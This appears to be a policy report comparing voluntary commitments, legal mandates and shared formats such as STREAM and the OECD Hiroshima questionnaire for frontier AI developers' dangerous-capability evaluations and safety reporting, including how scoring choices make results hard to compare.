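# Mandatory and voluntary common formats for AI evaluation and reporting: does legal authority change what developers do?

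## What a common format is, and how to tell whether a law changed behaviour

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and most publish some account of the results. They started doing this before any law required it. Since 2025, the European Union's AI Act and laws in several US states, including California, have made parts of this testing and reporting compulsory.

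A common format is a shared template, question list or method that makes different developers' tests or reports comparable. A mandate is a legal duty to test or report that a public body can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels a developer to make or keep. Developers can share a format without any law requiring it, and a law can require a report but let each company decide what goes into it. It is hard to tell whether mandates change what developers do, because companies were already doing much of what the new laws require.

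### The basic documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help (wording reproduced in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

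A developer publishes a model report, also known as a system card or model card, with a particular model to describe its test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach that Critical level and describes the protections OpenAI added in response.

An evaluation is a single test of some ability. The Astra card includes the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Human virologists average about 22%.

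### Why two developers' results often do not compare

Anthropic released a model two days before Astra, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) includes the same virology test. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 0.58. OpenAI gives Astra 55.78%, or 63.11% if every refusal to answer counts as a success. SecureBio tested Astra separately, left out the questions it refused, and got 57.8%. So even with the same test and release dates two days apart, Astra is behind Mythos, level with it or ahead of it, depending on how refusals are treated. Anthropic used another method for refusals, taking several scores in the group of tests that includes this one from an earlier version of the model without safeguards.

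OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its model with a strong expert (31%, its estimate of the 80th percentile), while Anthropic uses the average expert (22.1%). Both models score above both baselines, so the difference doesn't matter here, but a model that scored 27% would have beaten only Anthropic's.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and tracks 16 steps from reaching a flaw to running the attacker's own code. OpenAI reports 100% for Astra, but warns that the training data may have included some of these old flaws. OpenAI gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ends in full control. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 of the 16 steps per attempt, about 74%, and reached full control in 222 of 410 runs, about 54%. A model that succeeded exactly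 once in five tries on every flaw would score 100% by OpenAI's method and 20% by Anthropic's count of full exploits. Anthropic also publishes a figure based on three randomly chosen attempts, which is closer to OpenAI's measure but not the same.

Such choices can hide a real change in a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how OpenAI reported the virology test for its earlier model o3. OpenAI used an easier version with a single correct answer, and o3 tied with its predecessor o1 at 59%. When SecureBio ran both models on the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

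Developers also differ in how they define the thresholds that turn scores into decisions. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes additional expected harm "at severe scale", so, as Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" line without crossing Google DeepMind's. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), many frameworks also don't specify whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. So when OpenAI places Astra at its top cyber level and Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two tiers, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the definitions.

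### Why companies converge without a law

Even so, the documents look similar. The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed twelve published safety policies. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary of its count, nine contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve include some accountability mechanism.

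Several motives could produce this, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. A business customer who has read one company's system card will ask the next vendor for one. A developer that publishes nothing looks bad beside those that do. Researchers often want their safety work in public, and they take their habits with them when they change jobs. Shared methods also contribute, without anyone intending it. Few outside groups build good tests of dangerous biology, so versions of the SecureBio test appeared in all three reports that Reed and colleagues examined. Access to information can also be a reward. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a reciprocal scheme in which only developers that share safety information receive it from the others.

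Companies may also hope to forestall regulation. A developer that already publishes a framework can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary, and if they pass one anyway, it will probably resemble what the developer already does.

None of these motives gives developers a strong reason to adopt the more demanding parts. Adding a heading on halting development is easy, but a precise threshold that outsiders could check might one day delay a product. Anterola and colleagues worry that competition can lower standards, since a company with strict, verifiable triggers faces rivals with vague ones. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its own framework that its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations do something similar.

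### What a law could add

The most obvious thing a law adds is coverage of developers that have not adopted a practice when most of their peers have. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the model reports of eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published biological risk tests. For xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, Ho and Berg found no information on whether anyone had run such tests. Concern for reputation had evidently not been enough to make those four publish such results by June 2025.

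A law could also specify what a report must contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) encourages industry bodies or regulators to produce standard templates so that readers can compare companies. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) judged that the industry had not settled on transparency norms by itself. They favoured disclosure rules with clear public standards, along with independent checks on what companies claim.

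A third possible gain, though an uncertain one, is liability for false statements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. These tests were mandatory, so a legal duty does not guarantee honesty, but the duty did give the authorities grounds to act once the fraud was discovered.

Finally, a law could stop companies from backsliding. A developer can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed cyber attacks as a serious risk but put off setting a threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped the category in the February 2026 version without ever setting one, although it kept running the tests. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI's biological risk section for o3 and the smaller o4-mini was substantially shorter than those it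 had published for earlier models.

### Four outcomes

"Did the law work?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

**Publication.** Did the developer put out the required document? Anyone can count this, which is why most claims about compliance rest on it.

**Format** is whether the document contains the items that the template or law lists, and a checklist can measure it. McCaslin and colleagues drew up one such checklist, STREAM, with 23 outside experts. It covers chemical and biological tests and comes with a three-page template. Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from spring 2025, all published before it. They found that 16 of its 23 criteria were met at least in part by one or more of the reports. Individual reports did much worse. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test. No report included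 a sample question or a concrete description of what result would overturn its conclusions.

A document passes on **content** if it tells a competent reader something that bears on the risk. A company can fill in every box and still fail this test. *STREAM* grades how an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for another reporting format, warns that developers may pass off a complete form as proof of a rigorous evaluation. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that the results in real reports often look strong, but that companies usually do not explain why those results indicate safety. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) says that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards.

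On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge reported in the Astra card, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the expert level of 80%. But the model had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90%. If OpenAI had published only the first score, the card would have been accurate but misleading.

**Conduct** is whether the company tests, secures or releases its models differently. This outcome matters most, but documents are poor evidence of it. OpenAI writes that it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new safeguards, and the public mostly cannot verify this. People with inside access can get better evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a METR risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information and let it publish without their approval. Such checks are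 still few, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes partly to scarce public information and the lack of any standard external audit.

Formal compliance means that developers publish more, and perhaps in a better format, without changing their conduct or the content of their documents. Counting published documents cannot detect it.

### The counterfactual problem

A law changed one of these outcomes if developers acted differently from how they would have acted without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the usual approach is to compare developers before and after the law, or regulated developers with unregulated ones. Both comparisons go wrong in ways that are at least partly predictable.

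A bill can spend months in a legislature, and a developer that expects it to pass will start drafting the documents it would require before it takes effect. Counting changes only from the effective date leaves out this early work and so underestimates the law's effect.

Legislators copy existing practice, which makes a law's effect hard to isolate. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and later laws turned versions of that promise into a duty. A company that was already publishing will show no change on the day the duty begins, so its next framework is not by itself evidence that the law changed anything. Anthropic, for example, keeps a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice, and both use the same definitions and the same tests of biological risk. Most of that material would probably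 survive if the laws were repealed. The compliance framework also contains two cyber tiers, while the voluntary policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. The law may be responsible for those tiers, or Anthropic may simply have found the compliance framework a convenient place to put them.

One jurisdiction's rule can also change behaviour everywhere. A developer normally issues one system card worldwide, so a Californian rule also changes what readers in Texas see. Someone comparing the two states would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect.

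Self-selection has the opposite effect. The companies that sign a voluntary code tend to be those that find it easy to follow, so comparing them with non-signatories makes the code look more effective than it is. Research samples have the same bias. Reed and colleagues chose only developers that had made a voluntary commitment and had published enough to assess, and they acknowledge that their three were already at the forefront.

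Where many developers already follow a practice voluntarily, a law requiring it can be expected to have a small average effect, even if it changes what most of the others do. Suppose 8 of 12 frontier developers already publish a safety framework. A law makes publication compulsory, and a year later 11 publish one. The share has risen by 25 percentage points, from 67% to 92%, but 3 of the 4 developers that weren't already publishing, or 75%, have started. The average effect is the effect on those 4 developers multiplied by their share of the industry: 75% × 4/12 = 25%. Even if every developer had obeyed the law, the average would have risen by only 33 points, and if 11 had been publishing beforehand, by only 8.

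But the 75% can be attributed to the law only if exactly 8 developers would have gone on publishing without it, and other assumptions fit the same observed numbers.

| What would have happened without the law | Developers publishing without it | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing would have changed | 8 | +25 points |
| Two laggards would have started anyway, to satisfy customers | 10 | +8 points |
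| One of the original eight would have stopped | 7 | +33 points |
| Two of the original eight had started only because the law was coming | 6 | +42 points |

The before-and-after figure is the same in every row, but the true effect varies fivefold. Choosing between the rows requires evidence beyond the count, such as when a late publisher began drafting, whether similar companies too small for the law to cover began publishing at the same time, or what developers do if a government withdraws the requirement. These figures also measure only publication. If the three newcomers each post two pages of general principles with no test results, the law may have raised publication by 25 points without affecting content.

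## Promises to governments: the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

Before the new laws took effect, governments asked developers for promises. Developers made one set to the White House in 2023 and another to the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Both sets help show what companies do when they have publicly promised to test and report but no regulator can punish them for failing to.

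### The White House promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. Both their own staff and independent experts would take part, and the tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber abilities, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The companies also promised to publish what their models can and cannot do, which uses are suitable, and what safety evaluations they had run.

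The companies set no deadline, but according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they were making the commitments "immediately" and meant to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody was assigned to check compliance. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

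The scope was also narrow. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having to report on it. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

### Scoring the signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, with two to seven for each. For example, the promise to research societal risks became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press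 reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points and Apple last with 4.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made audio and images | 92% |
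| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | 34% |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 23% |

The 92% average is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do averaged 84%.

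The 64% score for public reporting also makes the companies' reporting look better than it was. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to sell them, and all but Apple listed inappropriate uses. But only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations, the part closest to a model report. Seven companies showed that they did internal red-teaming, and only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered all the listed risks.

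"Third-party reporting" here means paying bounties to outsiders who find flaws and tell the company about them, not outside evaluators publishing results. Eight companies scored zero, which surprised Wang and colleagues, since a company that wants people to claim a bounty has good reason to advertise it.

The 23% figure for weight security is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 17%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in one count and full marks in the other. Weight security has the lowest score of the eight on either figure.

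The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Forum membership itself raised some scores, because companies could earn a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most of those that earned it did so through the Forum. But this was only one point in thirty, too little to explain the gap between members and other companies.

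It is harder to tell whether Forum membership or early signing matters, because all six Forum members had signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. This hints that signing early did little by itself, but Inflection is only one company. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the promises may have changed the highest-scoring companies least.

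### What the scores leave open

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the public reporting commitment included a promise to publish. A company might, for example, guard its model weights well but not disclose how, because too much detail could help a thief.

A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Where a commitment was vaguely worded, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got its point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual exploitation there.

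The scores are weakest as evidence of what companies would have done without the commitments. The automated part of the search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for a practice it had adopted months before making the promise. The researchers scored no companies that had declined to sign, so the signatories have no comparison group. They recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish a report on what they did about each one, partly so that readers can judge whether anything changed. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its promises to its actions.

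### Seoul: a document and a date

The Seoul promise was easier to check. On 21 May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not do so would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The text describes the commitments as voluntary and contains no penalty for breaking them.

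There was reason to doubt that companies would follow through. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

The deadline was 10 February 2025. By mid-March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Some of these may have missed the date by a few weeks. xAI certainly missed it in substance, because it had published only a draft and released the final version only in August. IBM and Samsung had issued documents that METR (2025) calls similar but did not count as frameworks. Inflection, Mistral,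 Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, had published nothing, and still hadn't when researchers later reviewed the frameworks.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, was more critical. Nine days after the deadline, it found that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Meta had published a framework, so the disagreement is partly about whether publishing one is enough or its contents also matter.

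Judged on publication alone, the Seoul promise has a decent record. Three of the original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had frameworks when they signed. Of the other 13, seven (54%) had published at least a draft ten months later. Counting IBM and Samsung as well brings the total to nine (69%). Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, published no framework. This is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores, because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the promise, because companies chose whether to sign and developers knew by then that the EU's AI Act would soon impose duties on the largest models.

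### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked at content. Their organisation, SaferAI, took risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 65 criteria. These fall into four groups of equal weight:

- how a company identifies risks;
- how it measures them and decides how much risk to accept;
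- what it does to reduce them;
- who inside the company makes the decisions and who checks them.

Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the framework never mentions the matter, to 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers applied the criteria to 12 frameworks, the ten above plus those of Magic and Nvidia, which joined the Seoul commitments later.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Low totals are to be expected when the yardstick comes from industries with decades of practice, so the researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. The answer was 54%, three times the median, so most of the frameworks fall well short of what other AI developers have already been willing to write down. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came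 third with 24%.)

One set of criteria covers whom a company promises to tell about its evaluation results. Scores ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic the highest. Anthropic promised summaries to the public, government bodies, its staff and its board, and said it would notify an authority if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. Google DeepMind wrote only that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous level and poses a material risk to public safety, and it did not commit to publishing results.

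All 12 companies scored zero on one of these criteria, a promise not to interfere with outside findings. No framework guarantees that an external evaluator can write its report independently and publish it without suppression. Companies sometimes allow this, as four of them did for METR's risk report, but their frameworks don't oblige them to do it again, so they could refuse when the findings are bad.

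The zero does not break the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. Other low scores are harder to excuse. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, yet eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for measurable risk thresholds, often because they relied on terms like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. The signatories also promised to stop if they could not control a risk. On that criterion no company scored above 50%, and xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". This is close to formal compliance, because the companies published the document they had promised but left out or blurred much of what outsiders would need to hold them to it.

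Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down. This also makes their scores a useful baseline for California's law, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Anyone can apply the same 65 criteria to the later versions. The baseline is slightly compromised because xAI finished its framework while California's legislature was already considering the bill.

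### Did disclosure get worse?

Voluntary practices can also fade. The longest record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published in three editions. They score each company on 100 yes/no questions about how it builds, tests and distributes its main model, with one point for each yes. Many of the questions concern things that no company promised a government, such as water use or organisation charts.

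| Edition | Companies | Questions | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Index team searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Companies wrote reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Seven companies wrote reports, team compiled six | 41 | 95 |

The changes of method make both the rise and the fall in the averages hard to interpret, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes them as an improvement followed by a decline.

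In 2023 the team used only what companies had already made public. In 2024 it asked them to fill in a report, where they could also disclose new information. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. The improvement was real, because this information did become public. It happened without government involvement, after academics sent companies a list of questions and said they would publish the scores.

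*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a different test from earlier editions because it replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. For example, earlier editions gave a point for describing a model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but the 2025 edition required a company to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

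The mix of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time, scoring 26, 32, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average is 49, so they account for about half of the 17-point drop. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 74% of the companies contacted sent in a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The lower participation probably reduced some scores, because a company that answers the questions itself can supply information that a search would miss.

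These objections don't explain all of the decline. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but left them out in 2025, so it disclosed less regardless of how the questions changed. The ranking also shifted. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. In each year, all six faced the same questions, so the change in their ranking is more informative than the averages, although new questions may suit some companies better than others. IBM's score rose to 95, the highest in the index's history, so companies can disclose far more if they choose to.

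For model reports, the most telling part of the index is its five questions about risk, including whether the company evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues gave xAI's Grok 3 and Mistral's Medium 3 no points on any of the five. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, affirming that they would report their models' capabilities and limitations. They were also among the four companies for which Ho and Berg found no biological risk tests.

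xAI then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Its framework, still a draft, had committed it to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, published the following month, no longer included those thresholds. xAI may have had good technical reasons for dropping them, but a reader had no way to tell, and nobody had the power to ask.

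### The case for promises

One advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The White House went from seven signatories to 15 in about two months, and few legislatures pass anything that quickly. The Seoul commitments also included companies from California, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, a wider reach than any one country's law could easily have. Voluntary commitments can also outlast a government. Wang and colleagues note that when President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, nobody undid the commitments that companies had made to his White House.

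The commitments also gave lawmakers something to copy. In 2023 few people could have said what a safety framework should contain. By 2025 there were a dozen examples, so legislators in California and the drafters of the EU's code of practice could require developers to publish a kind of document that already existed. Some supporters had wanted binding rules from the start. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, an executive at the Washington think tank CNAS, called the White House commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

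This is a good argument for starting with promises, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. A company can sign, get good publicity and then do nothing, and Wang and colleagues warn that signing may itself make it look as if the company has acted. Mistral signed at Seoul alongside Anthropic and OpenAI but never published a framework. The main consequence was that the Midas Project named it in a press release.

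## Shared formats without legal force: the OECD questionnaire and industry evaluation methods

At Seoul, each company promised a document but chose its own format. The G7 has tried asking every company the same questions. Its Hiroshima Process, begun in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, opened a questionnaire on how companies follow that code. Industry groups and researchers have also worked on common methods for evaluating AI. No law requires anyone to use any of these formats or methods.

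### Who wrote the questions

G7 officials oversaw the drafting of the questionnaire, with support from the OECD and advice from businesses, academics and civil society groups, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). In the summer of 2024, 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft. They included developers of advanced AI and AI auditing firms, so the kinds of companies that would answer the questions helped to shape them.

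The finished version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 mostly open-ended questions in seven sections, about topics such as how a company identifies risks, protects its models and labels AI-made content. A company types its answers into an online form and confirms that they are truthful to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full, without reviewing or verifying them, and invites companies to update their reports every year.

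### Who answered

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* records that thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to taking part when the questionnaire opened. The deadline was 15 April 2025. Twelve of them had reports online by 23 April, and Amazon's followed at the end of October. This is a better record than that of the Seoul commitments, but filling in a questionnaire is much easier than deciding when to stop developing a model.

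By the end of 2025, 25 organisations had filed. The OECD published another 35 reports in 2026, up to late November, and 16 of those came from organisations that had also filed the year before. Most of the newcomers do not train frontier models. They include the Paris transport operator RATP and several small consultancies. Among large developers, the picture looks like this (Google's two reports are an inference from incomplete listings):

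| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
| Amazon | Filed | Pledged, not filed |
| Cohere | Not filed | Filed |
| Mistral | Not filed | Pledged, not filed |
| Meta, xAI | Not filed | Not filed |

The pledges in the last column date from May 2026, when 57 organisations pledged to complete a revised version of the questionnaire, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. About 20 of them had done so six months later. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent, but only organisations from certain countries are eligible, and China does not appear to be one of them.

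xAI and Mistral are familiar from the previous section, where they also disclosed least about risk. A questionnaire that companies may ignore has the same gap in coverage as a pledge that they may ignore. Meta is a different case, since it had published both a safety framework and biological risk tests. It evidently saw little reason to answer the OECD as well.

### One question, two answers

The first question is how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with its Preparedness Framework, which requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with a "High" capability score or further develops one with a "Critical" score. The report also lists eight kinds of risk, from misuse to unclear responsibilities when other companies build on OpenAI's models.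 OpenAI says it weighs each risk's likelihood and impact against defined thresholds, but does not say what they are.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question with one sentence referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub. It answers most of the other questions the same way.

The Anthropic page, now part of its *Voluntary Commitments*, describes capability thresholds tied to required protections, much as OpenAI's framework does, so the questionnaire answers don't show that OpenAI classifies risks more carefully. But readers have to leave the questionnaire to see this, and the page has changed since Anthropic filed its report. It now covers compliance with California's law, which the state had not yet passed at the time of filing. The OECD's archive therefore records the date of Anthropic's answer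 but not the page's original content.

The two companies gave the same answer, "yes", to question 1d, which asks whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. These answers are easy to compare but contain almost no information.

### What the first round produced

The other reports have similar problems. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of the 24 reports available by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with material on particular models, and one focused on models. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge whether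 these worked.

Bogen and colleagues partly blame the wording. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining how it does X. They also noticed that developers under heavy public scrutiny, which could have given the most detail, sometimes gave less and pointed to their own published documents instead. This resembles formal compliance, although no law required them to answer.

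The best evidence that answering the questions changed what companies do comes from participants' own accounts. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* reports that, according to participants, preparing a report clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This benefit is plausible, and a company could get it even if nobody read its report. But these organisations chose to take part, so they were unlikely to say that the exercise had been useless.

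### The 2026 revision

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its questionnaire on 28 May 2026. The main change is that many open questions now have tick boxes, often followed by a request for an explanation. The form also separates companies that train models from those that build applications on them or only use them, so each group can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also adds questions about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with some autonomy.

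Tick boxes make reports easier to compare but hide differences in the testing. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0*, a developer can tick "Independent third-party red teaming" whether outsiders had the model for an afternoon or for six months. Developers can answer another question by listing which evaluation summaries they publish and where to find them, without giving the results.

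A new question, 1A, is more promising. It asks how a company sets the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless it reduces them. A company without formal thresholds may instead describe how it makes such decisions. This is close to what the Seoul frameworks were supposed to contain, and good answers would let readers compare companies on an important point, although a company can still reply with a link.

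### How the method changes the score

Better questions would not make test results comparable, because a score depends on how the developer ran the test. The following example goes through a developer's choices, in order, for an imaginary test of laboratory biology.

1. **Which version of the model to test.** The released model may refuse many questions, and its score then depends on how the developer counts refusals, as it did for Astra. A version trained not to refuse might score something else again.
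2. **How to prompt it.** The developer can present the bare question, or add worked examples and let the model reason at length before answering. A poor prompt can make a capable model look weak.
3. **Which tools to allow.** A model that can search the scientific literature and run code may solve problems that it would fail from memory.
4. **How many attempts to give it.** If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 20%, that is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 89% for ten.
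5. **Whom to compare it with.** Besides choosing between average and strong experts, the developer decides whether they may use the internet and whether they get an hour or a week.

The right choice in each case depends on the purpose. Counting the best of ten attempts makes sense for a cyber attack, where the attacker can usually see at once whether code works and can try again if it doesn't. It makes less sense for a biological protocol if a novice would need weeks to find out that the instructions were wrong.

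Outside testers may not get to choose whether a model's safeguards are on during a test. The 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* contrasts Google DeepMind, which let external testers turn its safety filters down or off, with Anthropic, which seemed to have given the UK's AI Safety Institute only shallow access to the model. If a model refuses requests during an outside test, the test may measure how well the refusals work but reveal little about what the model could do without them.

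### Three attempts at a common method

To meet STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests described in the first section, a developer can use any test but must disclose these choices. It reports which version of the model it tested and how that version differs from the released one, whether safeguards were active, how it tried to get the model's best performance, and how uncertain the score is. It also reports who was in the human comparison group, a sample question, and a result that would have changed its conclusion.

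MLCommons, an industry consortium, standardizes the test itself. Its AILuminate benchmark tests every system with the same prompts, covering 12 categories of hazard such as violent crime and self-harm. It grades each system on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", based on how often it gives unsafe answers. This makes results easy to compare, but a model could earn a high grade by refusing reliably while still having dangerous abilities that an attacker could use by getting around the refusals. AILuminate therefore can't replace the biological and cyber tests in system cards, which measure such abilities.

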